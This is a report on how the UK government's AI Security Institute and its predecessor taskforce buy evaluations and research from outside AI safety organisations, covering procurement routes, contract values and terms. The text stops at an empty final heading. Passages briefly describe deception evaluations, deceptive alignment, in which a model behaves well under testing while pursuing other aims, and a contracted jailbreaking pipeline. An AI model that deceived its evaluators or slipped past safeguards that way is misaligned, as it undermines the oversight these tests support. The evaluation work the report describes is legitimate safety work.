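# The British government as client and partner of London's independent AI safety organisations

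## The government buyer and the organisations it deals with

Since 2023 the British government has paid outside organisations to test advanced AI systems, funded some of their research and taken their advice. It does most of this through the AI Security Institute (AISI), its research body for advanced AI risks. Many of the organisations AISI deals with are safety organisations, meaning nonprofits or firms outside both government and the AI developers that study, test or advise on the risks of AI. London has a sizeable cluster of them, and AISI grew up alongside them. But AISI may not be their main customer, since published contract notices show that the money often went to suppliers outside London or to large consultancies.

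### Evaluations, and why the government looks outside for them

An evaluation is a set of tasks and a scoring method that measures what an AI model can do or tends to do. In a simple cyber evaluation, testers hide a short piece of text on a practice computer with a known weakness and give the model tools to retrieve it. They run many such tasks, graded by how much skill a person would need, and compare success rates between models. On apprentice-level cyber tasks, the rate rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *UK report quantifies rapid advances in frontier AI capabilities*. A newer measure is the length of task that a model can reliably finish. The minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that in AISI's cyber tests this length had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that the most recent models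 were well above the trend.

Other evaluations test for tendencies, such as deception. An evaluator might give a model a goal and a reason to hide how it pursues that goal, then check whether the model's account of its actions matches what it did.

The models that matter most to the government are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The British state builds none of them, and most come from American and Chinese companies. The government's first AI safety team, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), argued in its first progress report that a neutral third party had to develop the tests for these models, "otherwise we risk AI companies marking their own homework". Third-party assurance is the general term for the checking of an AI system by a body that neither built nor uses it.

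By that argument, the testers should be outside the companies, but they could work in a government laboratory. The government looked beyond its own staff because it was short of people. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the Frontier AI Taskforce, conceded in its second progress report that it could not compete with the companies on pay, and the Taskforce hoped its mission would attract people instead (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). Testing also needs specialists in fields as different as biology and computer security, and in 2023 several outside groups already had such people working for them.

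### From taskforce to institute

The government announced an AI Foundation Model Taskforce with £100 million in April 2023 (Computer Weekly, *Government AI taskforce appoints new advisory board members*). When Hogarth arrived in June, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) employed one frontier AI researcher, with three years' experience in the field. The team became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. It tracked its growth by its researchers' combined years of experience, and reported 50 years in September and 150 by the end of October.

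The Taskforce was legally and financially an ordinary part of DSIT, though it was talked about as a start-up inside government. The department's permanent secretary was accountable for its spending, the Treasury's spending controls applied to it, and Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the DSIT secretary of state. AISI, its successor, kept the same arrangement, which is why DSIT signs AISI's contracts.

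In late October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that the Taskforce's work would continue in a permanent AI Safety Institute. A global summit on AI safety followed at Bletchley Park in November. Within months the institute reported that it had begun pre-deployment testing, the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. By May 2024 it had over 30 technical researchers and was opening an office in San Francisco. It had also open-sourced Inspect, its software for writing and running evaluations, according to the institute's *Our fourth progress report*. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, with what the institute describes as a more focused remit.

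DSIT (2026) said in its annual report and accounts for 2025–26 that the AI Security Institute (AISI) had over 100 technical staff and had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The department set aside £240 million for AISI over the four years from 2026–27, an average of £60 million a year. AISI gives its own funding as £66 million per financial year, which is close to that average, though the two figures may not count the same things. In October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million, equal to half the four-year sum.

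These amounts are large for AI safety but small for the department. The £66 million is about 0.4% of the £15.5 billion that DSIT and its public bodies spent in 2025–26. Some of it also has to cover the institute's own staff and computing, so not all of it reaches outside organisations. The institute advertises more than £15 million in grants, which would be under a quarter of one year's funding even if it were all paid out in a single year.

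AISI's position in Whitehall is now less settled than its budget. It was a directorate of DSIT until July 2026, when the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the business department and moved its digital brief to the culture department (Civil Service World, *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS*, 2026). The minister for AI holds posts in both the merged department and the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office announced the institute's vice-chair in September (*Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). When the institute's directors published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* at the end of November (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's website still described AISI as part of DSIT.

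### No power to demand a model

AISI cannot order a developer to hand over a model, so it relies on voluntary promises of access. The first came in June 2023, when several large AI companies, including Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, promised the government early and deeper access to their systems. DSIT reports that AISI has since secured access agreements with the major frontier developers, but these are also voluntary.

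In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members of Parliament oversee the merged department, places the lack of statutory powers for model access second among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The committee points out that AISI is not a regulator, and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a developer will share a model before release or disclose an incident, or oblige it to act when AISI's safety assessment differs from its own. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), writing soon after a 17-day interruption in the institute's access, add in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that only legislation would change this.

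AISI can pay an outside organisation to build an evaluation, but the contract alone cannot give the organisation's staff access to an unreleased model. That access still requires the developer's consent.

### The partners of 2023

The Taskforce announced its first partners in September 2023 and had 11 by the end of October.

| Organisation | Home | Announced | Work with the Taskforce |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
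| ARC Evals (later METR) | Berkeley, California | September | Assessing risks just beyond the frontier before the summit |
| Redwood Research | Berkeley, California | September | The same agenda, in a looser role |
| RAND | Santa Monica, California | September | The same agenda, in a looser role |
| Trail of Bits | New York | September | Risks where cyber security and frontier AI meet |
| Collective Intelligence Project | United States | September | Evaluations of social effects |
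| Center for AI Safety | San Francisco | September | Links with the wider scientific community |
| Advai | London | October | Part of a set of studies on specialised human skills and AI risk |
| Faculty | London | October | Part of the same set of studies |
| Gryphon Scientific | Maryland | October | Part of the same set of studies |
| Apollo Research | London | October | Risks from loss of human control over AI |
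| OpenMined | International nonprofit | October | Software to support research across governments and laboratories |

All six of the September partners were American. Three of the five that joined in October were from London, making three of the final eleven. The Taskforce published its first list eight weeks before the summit. It was in a hurry and went first to groups with a track record, such as ARC Evals, which had already tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic before their release.

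The term "partnership" covered quite different arrangements. A government notice from October, reprinted in North East Technology Park's *Frontier AI Taskforce brings in leading technical organisations to research risks* (2023), describes the arrangements with Advai, Gryphon Scientific and Faculty as contracts. The Collective Intelligence Project lent the Taskforce its two co-founders on secondment. The Taskforce promised only to engage with Redwood and RAND. An organisation's place on the list therefore shows that it had contact with the government, but only sometimes that it was paid.

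The three London organisations also had little in common. Faculty was an established commercial AI company that had worked with the public sector for years. Advai, by its own account, had grown out of contracts with the Ministry of Defence. *Announcing Advai's selection for the UK Government's Frontier AI Taskforce* (Carruthers, 2023) presents this history as a selling point. Only Apollo Research, founded in 2023, was a young safety group that a new government customer might have shaped from the start.

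### The London organisations

The London organisations fall into three groups. Evaluators and technical firms do work that a government can commission one project at a time. Apollo Research studies the behaviour and internal workings of language models, particularly deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing some other aim. Faculty builds AI systems for companies and public bodies and also tests frontier models. Advai, whose original market was defence, tests AI systems for weaknesses.

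A second group of nonprofits houses or trains researchers. The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) runs a shared office for safety researchers and small organisations. ARENA teaches programmers the engineering skills that technical safety research requires, BlueDot Impact runs AI safety courses for a much broader intake, and Pivotal Research offers research fellowships. These groups mostly supply skilled people, so the government may benefit a good deal without ever ordering an evaluation from them, either by later hiring those people or because they work as evaluators at other organisations.

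The policy institutes supply analysis and advice. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which began in Oxford, studies how governments and companies should handle advanced AI. In its annual report for 2025, GovAI said it had hosted cohorts in both London and Washington for the first time. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience advises on extreme risks, including those from AI and biology. The Ada Lovelace Institute, set up by the Nuffield Foundation, works on the effects of data and AI on society, a wider subject than frontier risk. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a much older defence and security institute, has taken up the narrower problem of how to give outside evaluators secure access to frontier models. RUSI's *Secure Access to Frontier AI Taskforce* includes people from Faculty, GovAI, METR and Google DeepMind, which suggests considerable overlap among evaluators, policy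 researchers and developers.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe GovAI, Apollo Research and Faculty as part of an ecosystem that emerged around AISI and the Bletchley summit, and credit it with 12,500 jobs and more than £1 billion a year. Those figures come from a government study of the whole British AI assurance market, including large consultancies and firms that check ordinary business software, so they are of very little use for judging a frontier safety group with a few dozen researchers. The word "around" could also mislead, because Faculty and GovAI both existed well before the Taskforce.

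### Other public buyers

Other parts of the state besides AISI have money for this work. The Ministry of Defence was a customer of Advai before the Taskforce existed. DSIT says it works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre, the branch of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises the public and industry, on cyber threats that AI has begun to change. The Treasury's October 2026 package added two cyber programmes outside AISI: £60 million for a National Cyber Shield, including a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber security innovators, and £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

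The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a public body that funds high-risk research. In its spending plans for 2026–27, DSIT (2026) gave ARIA a capital budget of £220 million, more than three times AISI's yearly funding, though ARIA spends it across many sciences. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) that much of the research ARIA funds is AI-related or AI-enabled. She also objected to ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, keeping that post while taking a senior role at Anthropic, which she considers a clear conflict of interest.

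Because there are several public buyers, an organisation that loses AISI's business may still have another part of government as a client. Counting only its contract with AISI may therefore understate its dependence on the state as a whole.

### Four channels

Under a contract, the government specifies a service and pays for it. DSIT can make a direct award, in which it states a legal ground for choosing one supplier without competition. It can also hold a short competition among the approved suppliers on a standing list, known as a dynamic purchasing system. Some deals are call-off contracts, under which the buyer orders work as needs arise, so the supplier may receive less than the headline value.

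Market-building programmes, such as DSIT's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund, spend public money to increase the number or quality of suppliers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would like AISI to go further and help anchor demand for British assurance firms by supporting government procurement. They say this would exceed its current remit and need a political decision. If they are right, then in November 2026 AISI still had no settled duty to sustain a domestic industry.

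A grant pays for a project that the recipient proposes. Some recipients have no legal entity, so an established organisation, called a fiscal sponsor, receives the money and signs on their behalf. Public records may then name the sponsor but not the group that did the work.

The last channel is unpaid exchange: advice, joint research and shared tools. Inspect is the clearest example. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. Because it is open source, they can do so without a contract. This channel leaves the fewest financial records, but it may affect an organisation's daily work more than a small payment would.

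Two questions apply to all four channels. The first is whether government demand turned London's safety organisations towards testing and policy, or whether the government mostly bought from groups already doing such work. Answering it requires comparing each organisation's work before and after it began to deal with the state. The second is whether reliance on one national customer weakens their independence. The useful measure here is customer share, the fraction of an organisation's yearly income that comes from one customer. A £300,000 contract is a tenth of yearly income for a group that takes in £3 million, but more than half for one that takes in £500,000.

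## How a contract for evaluations is awarded

A contract for evaluations starts when a research team at AISI wants tests but has too few people to build them. DSIT's commercial staff choose a legal route for hiring a supplier, and the department then signs the contract, publishes a notice and pays as the supplier delivers the work. The route determines whether a safety organisation has to compete for the work and whether it must first join a government list of suppliers.

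### Defining the need

AISI adapted its early cyber tests, in which a model hunts for hidden text, from public "capture the flag" challenges. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute moved on from these tests because they were too simple and unrealistic for advanced models and poorly represented the monitoring a real defender would have in place. AISI began to design its own practice networks, with several operating systems and defensive software. A model may also have seen the solutions to public challenges in training, which gave AISI a reason to order private ones.

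The team writes a specification of what it needs. In a contract with the American firm Pattern Labs, DSIT (2024) ordered sets of questions for the capabilities it cared about most, reasons to think the questions measured those capabilities well, and advice on using the questions. The reasons matter as much as the questions because a poor test could make a dangerous model look safe.

Some contracts give the supplier more freedom than others. When AISI advertised for chemistry and biology work in DSIT's *AISI Chem/Bio LLM Evaluations*, it had already chosen two main methods and wanted help developing them. In late 2025 it let bidders propose their own method for monitoring the risks of AI in critical infrastructure such as energy and water. RAND Europe, a research institute in Cambridge, won that contract, and DSIT's *Order Form* (2025) includes the specification. AISI still required the supplier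 to use both qualitative and quantitative evidence and to involve regulators in the design.

### Direct award

The Public Contracts Regulations 2015 normally required a competition for contracts above a set value. Regulation 32(2)(b)(ii) made an exception where, for technical reasons, only one supplier could do the work. A department could use this exception only if no reasonable alternative existed and it had not artificially narrowed its requirements to exclude other suppliers.

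DSIT relied on this exception in early 2024, when it bought suites of evaluation tasks from Rethink Priorities, an American research nonprofit. According to DSIT's *Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)* (2024), the price was £155,011.76 and Rethink Priorities submitted the only tender. DSIT's only justification was that the "services can only be supplied by Rethink Priorities owing to technical reasons", and it did not identify the skill or tool that made the supplier unique.

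DSIT used the same sentence, changing only the name, for a contract with Gryphon Scientific listed on Find a Tender, the government's website for larger contracts. The sentence appears again, for Pattern Labs, in DSIT's *Cyber, Safeguarding and Advisory Work*. The claim could still be true. Few groups had written tasks for testing frontier models by then, and AISI was in a hurry. But outsiders could not check whether anyone else could have done the work.

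Rethink Priorities had already started work when the notice appeared on 15 February. DSIT (2024) gives the start date as 8 January on Contracts Finder, a second government website, although it dated the contract itself to 15 February on Find a Tender. In March, DSIT extended the work to the end of that month and raised the contract's value by exactly half, to £232,517.64 (*Amendment to 'Creating suites of tasks (‘evals’)'*, DSIT, 2024). A Pattern Labs contract grew by the same proportion that spring, to £293,151 (Contracts Finder, 2024). The 2015 regulations capped some kinds of mid-contract increase at 50% of the original value, which probably explains the match. The first Rethink Priorities notice therefore understates the contract's final value by a third.

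### Competition on a standing list

AISI's main competitive route has been RM6200, the government's dynamic purchasing system for AI. It used the system for biology tests in 2024, for example (DSIT, *LLM Bio Benchmarking*, 2024). The Government Commercial Agency (GCA), called the Crown Commercial Service (CCS) until April 2026, runs the system and explains the procedure in *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. A buyer picks filters that describe its need, and the system returns every supplier that matches all of them. The buyer then invites those suppliers to bid against a detailed specification. Leaving out an eligible supplier may breach procurement law. Each shortlist expires after two working days because new suppliers can join at any time.

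A place on such a list brings no income by itself. Under CCS's *RM3764.3 DPS core terms v2.1*, which govern a sister system for cyber security, the agency pays each supplier one penny to make the agreement legally binding and guarantees no work. Each order is a separate contract between the supplier and a department.

RM6200 is also a rather awkward fit for safety work. Its main products are AI applications, data analytics, chatbots and medical software, and do not include testing models for dangerous abilities. DSIT placed the RAND Europe order under headings that included "Virtual Assistants and Chatbots". A small evaluator that registered only under headings that seemed to describe its work could miss an invitation.

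The largest of the Rethink Priorities contracts came through this system. DSIT announced in *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) that it had chosen Rethink Priorities UK, a company in Eastbourne, from 18 bidders. Thirteen of the bidders, including the winner, were small or medium-sized firms. The contract's subject matched the remit of the AI Security Institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems Team, which evaluates how well models can carry out cyberattacks and work on their own for long periods.

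DSIT gave quality 70% of the marks, price 20% and social value 10%. These weights favour a group with excellent researchers over one that is merely cheap. For example, a bidder scoring 80 out of 100 for quality, 50 for price and 60 for social value would total 56 + 10 + 6 = 72. A cheaper rival scoring 65 for quality, 100 for price and 60 for social value would total 45.5 + 20 + 6 = 71.5 and narrowly lose. Social value means wider benefits to society, the economy or the environment, and in the RAND Europe specification DSIT expected suppliers to provide it without a separate budget.

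The 2025 contract drew competing bids, whereas the year before DSIT had found only one capable supplier and made a direct award. By mid-2025, then, AISI could get real competition for cyber evaluations. The earlier judgement may still have been right, because the 2025 contract covered much broader work and the field had grown in the meantime.

That contest is easy to miss in the published record. DSIT filed the 2025 result under the heading "award of a contract without prior publication of a call for competition", which it had also used for the direct award. Only the number of tenders and a short note, "RM6200 AI DPS Call-off", show that suppliers competed. A count of direct awards based on the headings alone would be too high.

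### Call-off contracts

Government notices use "call-off" loosely. DSIT applies it to any order under RM6200, even one with a fixed list of deliverables. The term also covers orders under a framework agreement, which is a similar list of suppliers but usually closed to new ones once it has begun. The Taskforce bought cyber evaluations this way before the Bletchley summit, under a six-week contract worth £406,100 (Contracts Finder, 2023).

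DSIT's *Pen-Testing (ITHC) Draw Down Contract for the AI Safety Institute* (2024) is a call-off contract in the narrower sense, because AISI could use a supplier for security checks as needed.

DSIT gave two values for the 2025 research partnership, an initial estimate of £2.5 million and a total of £5 million. The department recorded no option to extend that would explain the doubling. The larger sum may be a ceiling on future orders, so Rethink Priorities may receive less than £5 million.

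### Who did the work

Rethink Priorities is an unexpected supplier of cyber tests. Davis, who founded it with Peter Wildeford in 2018, wrote that they wanted to supply the rigorous comparisons charities need to spend money well. In a later funding appeal, it listed its areas as global health and development, animal welfare, surveys, and "worldview investigations", which include AI and digital minds. Its core budget for 2026 was $7.5 million, so a contract worth up to £5 million is very large for it.

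Rethink Priorities has also acted as a fiscal sponsor, reportedly for Apollo Research among others. DSIT named no subcontractor or sponsored project in its 2024 or 2025 notice, so neither supports the conclusion that Apollo did the work and Rethink Priorities handled the paperwork. In 2025 DSIT recorded the winner as a single organisation, which rules out a joint bid but not the use of subcontractors.

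A third contract, for private capture-the-flag tasks, has a fuller record. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) lists Crystal Peak as a key subcontractor, so Rethink Priorities has held at least one AISI contract on which another organisation was due to do a substantial part of the work. A similar arrangement on the other two contracts is plausible, but this form does not show who any subcontractors were.

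| | Evaluation tasks | Private cyber tasks | Research partnership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start or signature | January 2024 | December 2024 | July 2025 |
| Route | Direct award | Order under RM6200 | Competition under RM6200 |
| Value | £155,011.76, later £232,517.64 | £545,000 | £2.5 million estimate, £5 million total |
| Supplier | Rethink Priorities, San Francisco | Rethink Priorities, San Francisco | Rethink Priorities UK, Eastbourne |
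| Named subcontractor | None | Crystal Peak | None |

According to public records, DSIT paid a supplier in California twice and engaged one in Eastbourne once. Some of the money may have reached people in London, but no published document shows it.

A researcher could easily overlook the contract for the private cyber tasks. DSIT (2025) published the notice on 2 October 2025, ten months after the work began and two days after it ended. The department misspelt the supplier's name and classified the contract as a "surveillance system".

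### Direct award since the Procurement Act

The Procurement Act 2023 replaced the 2015 regulations for new procurements from 24 February 2025. Paragraph 6 of Schedule 5 keeps the exception that allows a direct award when only one supplier is capable. The test, as quoted in a notice on Find a Tender, requires that only one supplier can do the work because competition is absent for technical reasons, and that no reasonable alternative to the work exists. This is close to the old rule, but a department must now normally announce a direct award before making it.

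One example is DSIT's contract with Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and needed an organisation to recruit and pay the writers, editors and designers. DSIT published two notices about the contract, both titled *International Resource* (2025). The first, on 23 April 2025, announced that the department intended to pay Mila £720,000 for this work without a competition. The second, on 19 May, confirmed the decision and set a standstill period of eight working days, during which DSIT could not sign and a rival could object. The earliest DSIT could sign was 2 June, 40 days after the first notice. In the Rethink Priorities case of 2024, the public learned of the contract 38 days after the work began.

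DSIT also gave a much longer explanation, citing two legal grounds: that only Mila could do the work for technical reasons, and that the contract continued earlier work, since Mila had helped to produce the previous editions. Ministers had appointed Bengio as chair, and DSIT argued that the writers should answer to him, which they would do most directly if his institute hired them. This argument follows fairly well from the ministers' choice of chair. DSIT also argued that Mila had the specialist knowledge to find the right experts, which is a weaker argument because other large institutes also know the field.

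The arrangement risks a conflict of interest because Bengio selects the writers and the institute he directs receives the money to employ them. The Act requires departments to assess such conflicts, and DSIT entered "Yes" beside "Conflicts assessment prepared/revised". The entry does not show which conflicts officials found or what they did about them.

These changes do not yet apply to much of AISI's buying. RM6200 dates from before the Act, and orders under it still follow the 2015 regulations, which is why DSIT used an old form to announce the July 2025 partnership. According to GCA, the government extended the system in November 2025 to February 2029. AISI can therefore keep placing orders under the old rules until then.

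### Ownership, confidentiality and publication

An order under RM6200 consists of a short form and a set of standard schedules. The form's special terms override the rest, and suppliers cannot add their own conditions. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024), which hired Faculty to survey AI safeguards, also made the company's bid part of the contract. The bid prevailed over the standard terms wherever DSIT judged that it offered the department a better deal, so Faculty could be held to generous promises it had made to win the work.

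DSIT usually keeps the intellectual property. It owns everything that RAND Europe delivers under the infrastructure contract. DSIT's *Order Form* (2024) for a December 2024 contract with Faculty gives AISI ownership but grants the company a permanent licence to reuse what it made. Faculty must tell AISI before each reuse, and AISI may refuse with reasonable justification. This limit matters to an evaluator, which could otherwise resell a good set of tasks to a developer or another government. AISI has reason to be strict, because tests lose their value if they leak into training data.

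DSIT also makes the final decision about whether and how to publish each output. RAND Europe has to prepare one version for the public and another that includes the sensitive parts. A supplier that wants to build a scientific reputation or warn the public depends on DSIT's decision.

Suppliers can also list information they regard as commercially sensitive, and DSIT decides whether to withhold it from people who request it under the Freedom of Information Act. RAND Europe listed its technical bid, costs and contacts, Faculty listed its fee, and Rethink Priorities listed nothing. The amount DSIT redacts from the published forms also varies widely. In the December 2024 contract with Faculty, it redacted even the subject and the start date, and cited the personal data exemption for the date.

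### Delivery, payment and the small supplier

Once work begins, AISI supervises it closely. Under the RAND Europe contract, the supplier reports in writing every week, answers queries within two working days, keeps a register of risks and arranges independent checks of its own work. Within the first 30 days it also writes a plan for emergencies and a plan for the end of the contract. DSIT reduced this work by limiting the plans to four and two pages respectively. A large consultancy has staff for such administration, but in a group of ten the person who does it may also be running the research.

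Deadlines are short. RAND Europe's first deliverable was due 25 days after the start, and the whole project within six months. AISI named the short timetable as a key risk and warned that it could not fix all the deadlines in advance. DSIT gave Faculty an initial three months for its December 2024 contract.

The wait for a contract to start can be harder on a small organisation than the deadlines. Bids for the private cyber tasks closed on 22 August 2024, but the contract did not begin until 3 December, and the parties signed it nine days after that. A nonprofit would have had to keep its specialists free all that time without knowing when the income would begin. Because of the delay, DSIT added a clause that let either side end the contract on 31 March 2025 with a month's notice, in case the next year's budget did not cover the rest.

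The government pays suppliers after they do the work. Under a December 2024 contract, it paid Faculty monthly in arrears, and the company had to cover computing costs up to a cap. DSIT tied RAND Europe's payments to deliverables and expected about two invoices in six months. It aimed to pay each invoice within 10 days and promised to pay within 30. If a supplier on those terms sent its first invoice with the third deliverable, at the end of March, the money could arrive in late April, almost four months after the start of the work. A team that costs £30,000 a month would need nearly £120,000 in reserve to cover that wait. The government also pays nothing extra when a report needs more rounds of revision than expected.

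The insurance requirement seems to be less of an obstacle than the amount suggests. The standard terms for the private cyber tasks required £5 million of employers' liability cover, but DSIT let Rethink Priorities provide $2 million instead. British law obliges most employers to hold £5 million, so the requirement was mainly a problem for a foreign supplier. DSIT also dropped its requirement for a financial guarantee and its usual schedule on suppliers in financial difficulty.

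The need for security clearance is harder to judge. RM6200 has optional schedules for background checks and for secret matters, but DSIT included neither in the two Faculty orders, the Rethink Priorities order or the RAND Europe order. AISI may still ask for clearance in other contracts, or before it gives someone access to its systems. An individual in Britain needs an organisation to sponsor their application for clearance, so a new group may have no cleared staff when it first bids.

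## Which suppliers were paid, for what and how much

DSIT has published at least 20 contracts under which outside suppliers did research, built evaluations or carried out closely related work for the Taskforce and AISI. The contracts began between September 2023 and January 2026 and are worth up to £27.7 million in total. The two biggest, at up to £5 million each, went to Rethink Priorities and Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies. Apollo Research is not among the suppliers.

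The values below include later increases. Where DSIT gave both an estimate and a higher total, as it did for Rethink Priorities in 2025, the table uses the total.

| Date | Supplier | Base | Type | Task | Route | Value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sep 2023 | Faculty | London | AI company | Safety research before the summit | Direct award | £487,325 |
| Sep 2023 | Trail of Bits | New York | Security firm | Cyber evaluations | Direct award | £406,100 |
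| Sep 2023 | Advai | London | AI testing firm | Safety research | Direct award | £122,870 |
| Jan 2024 | Rethink Priorities | San Francisco | Nonprofit | Evaluation tasks | Direct award | £232,518 |
| Jan 2024 | Faculty | London | AI company | Jailbreaks, phishing and other research | Direct award | £1,054,475 |
| Jan 2024 | FutureHouse | San Francisco | Nonprofit | Biology evaluations | Direct award | £235,084 |
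| Jan 2024 | Gryphon Scientific | Maryland | Biosecurity firm | Analysis and research | Direct award | £392,487 |
| Feb 2024 | Pattern Labs | United States | Security firm | Cyber evaluations and advice | Direct award | £293,151 |
| Jul 2024 | Deloitte | London | Large consultancy | Chemistry and biology benchmarks | Standing list, 4 bids | £400,000 |
| Oct 2024 | Smarter Society | London | Small firm | Running a fund for evaluations | Standing list | £2,300,000 |
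| Nov 2024 | Faculty | London | AI company | Survey of safeguards | Standing list | £298,630 |
| Dec 2024 | Rethink Priorities | San Francisco | Nonprofit | Private cyber tasks | Standing list | £545,000 |
| Dec 2024 | Capgemini | Woking | Large consultancy | Help with finding evaluation partners | Standing list | £1,875,000 |
| Jan 2025 | Frontier Economics | London | Economics consultancy | Research and analysis on call | Two-stage competition | £3,000,000 |
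| Feb 2025 | Amber Labs | London | Small or medium-sized firm | "Research Unit Strategy Services" | CCS agreement, 4 bids | £4,900,000 |
| May 2025 | Mila | Montreal | Nonprofit | Staff for the International AI Safety Report | Direct award | £720,000 |
| Jul 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | Eastbourne | Nonprofit | Cyber and autonomy research | Standing list, 18 bids | £5,000,000 |
| Aug 2025 | Prolific | Delaware (as listed) | Recruitment platform | Participants for human studies | Standing list, 2 bids | £5,000,000 |
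| Oct 2025 | SaferAI | Paris | Nonprofit | Review of AISI's risk methods | Direct award | £63,543 |
| Jan 2026 | RAND Europe | Cambridge | Nonprofit | AI risks to infrastructure | Standing list | £348,959 |
| **Total** | | | | | | **£27,675,142** |

The total excludes ordinary support for AISI, such as £150,000 of IT security checks by the Welsh firm Arcanum and £1 million of legal services from Dentons. Stotles' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* lists the Dentons contract.

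### What the work involved

The earliest contracts mostly paid for ways to measure whether a model could help someone do harm. Trail of Bits was to develop structured tests of cyber skill, according to DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023). DSIT published almost no detail about its contracts with Faculty and Advai that autumn. Its *AI Safety Research Services* describes Faculty's work only as linked to "a unique capability" of the company, and DSIT used nearly the same words for Advai's. Faculty's contract ran until 3 November, the day after the Bletchley summit ended (Contracts Finder, 2023), so the work was probably meant for the summit.

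Faculty's next contract was worth more than twice as much, at about £350,000 a month for three months. Contracts Finder (2024) lists four tasks. The first concerned multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. The second was a "jailbreaking pipeline", presumably software that tries many prompts to see which get past a model's safeguards. The third concerned spear-phishing, in which a fraudster writes a message tailored to one victim. The fourth, "bio data obfuscation", is harder to interpret, but may have involved disguising hazardous biological information so that researchers could use it safely.

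Several suppliers worked on biology. DSIT (2024) hired FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientific research, to write "tool-enabled" evaluations. These let a model use outside software, such as a database of genes, which is closer to how a real user would work than answering questions from memory. Deloitte was to build automated benchmarks covering the full range of relevant chemistry and biology skills (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, *AI Safety Institute*, 2024). An automated benchmark is a large set of questions with a marking scheme that a computer can apply. A good one still takes a lot of expert labour. In a similar order listed in Stotles' *AISI ChemBio*, AISI wanted specialists to write the questions and marking rules, and to sit the test themselves so that it could compare a model's score with an expert's.

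Researchers run human uplift studies to find out whether a model would help a beginner in practice, which high benchmark scores do not prove. Some participants attempt a task with an AI model and others attempt it without one, and the uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial (2025), the purchasing team that DSIT shares with the energy department, hired Prolific to supply participants for about 20 such studies, with an average of 200 people per study for roughly four hours each, or some 16,000 hours in total. Prolific also has to recruit for 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people, most with about 1,000 participants but some with as many as 25,000. The contract covers the participants' pay, so a good part of the £5 million probably goes to them.

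Other contracts were for general research capacity. Frontier Economics, a London consultancy, won a two-year call-off contract worth up to £3 million that began in January 2025. AISI wanted a supplier that already knew its work and could start new projects quickly, and it orders each project through a separate statement of work (Contracts Finder, 2025). Amber Labs won a larger contract, worth £4.9 million, a few weeks later, but DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial's *AISI RU Strategy Services* (2025) describes the work only as "Research Unit Strategy Services" and gives no deliverables or end date. This doesn't show whether Amber Labs did research, planned it or managed the people doing it.

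SaferAI's contract was far smaller and reversed the usual roles, since the government paid this French safety group to review AISI's own methods of assessing risk (DESNZ & DSIT Group Commercial, 2025).

### Who received the money

Suppliers with London addresses won contracts worth £12.6 million, or 45% of the total. Four-fifths of that went to Amber Labs, Frontier Economics and Smarter Society, none of which belongs to London's cluster of AI safety groups. Faculty and Advai, which do belong to it, won four contracts worth £1.96 million, or 7% of the total. Faculty also does a great deal of work unrelated to safety. Excluding Faculty leaves only Advai's single contract from 2023, which is 0.4% of the total.

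Nonprofits won £7.1 million, or 26%, but none was based in London. Rethink Priorities won about four-fifths of this. RAND Europe also belongs in the group, although DSIT answered "No" when asked whether it was a voluntary, community or social enterprise. Stotles' *CNI Monitoring* gives its name as "RAND Europe Community Interest", which suggests that it is a community interest company, a British legal form for businesses that exist to benefit the public.

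Rethink Priorities is the largest supplier, with 21% of the total if its American and British bodies are counted together. That ranking depends on counting the 2025 partnership at its full £5 million. If the partnership is counted at DSIT's initial estimate instead, Prolific would be the largest supplier with 20%, Rethink Priorities would have 13%, and the nonprofit share would drop to 18%.

The eight contracts that began before March 2024 averaged about £400,000, and DSIT justified all of them as direct awards. Faculty won 48% of their value. The 12 that followed averaged £2 million, and only two were direct awards. Bigger contracts require bigger reserves of staff and cash, which may partly explain why consultancies did well later. Deloitte, Capgemini and Frontier Economics together won 19% of the total.

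Some of the money may have reached smaller organisations indirectly, since Smarter Society and Capgemini were both meant to help AISI obtain evaluations from others. Their contracts total almost £4.2 million. Neither government register shows an award to Apollo Research, but it may have been paid this way, as may other London groups missing from the table, including GovAI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the organisations that train researchers. There is no published evidence of such payments, and grants are a more likely source of public money for some of these groups.

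### Traps in the notices

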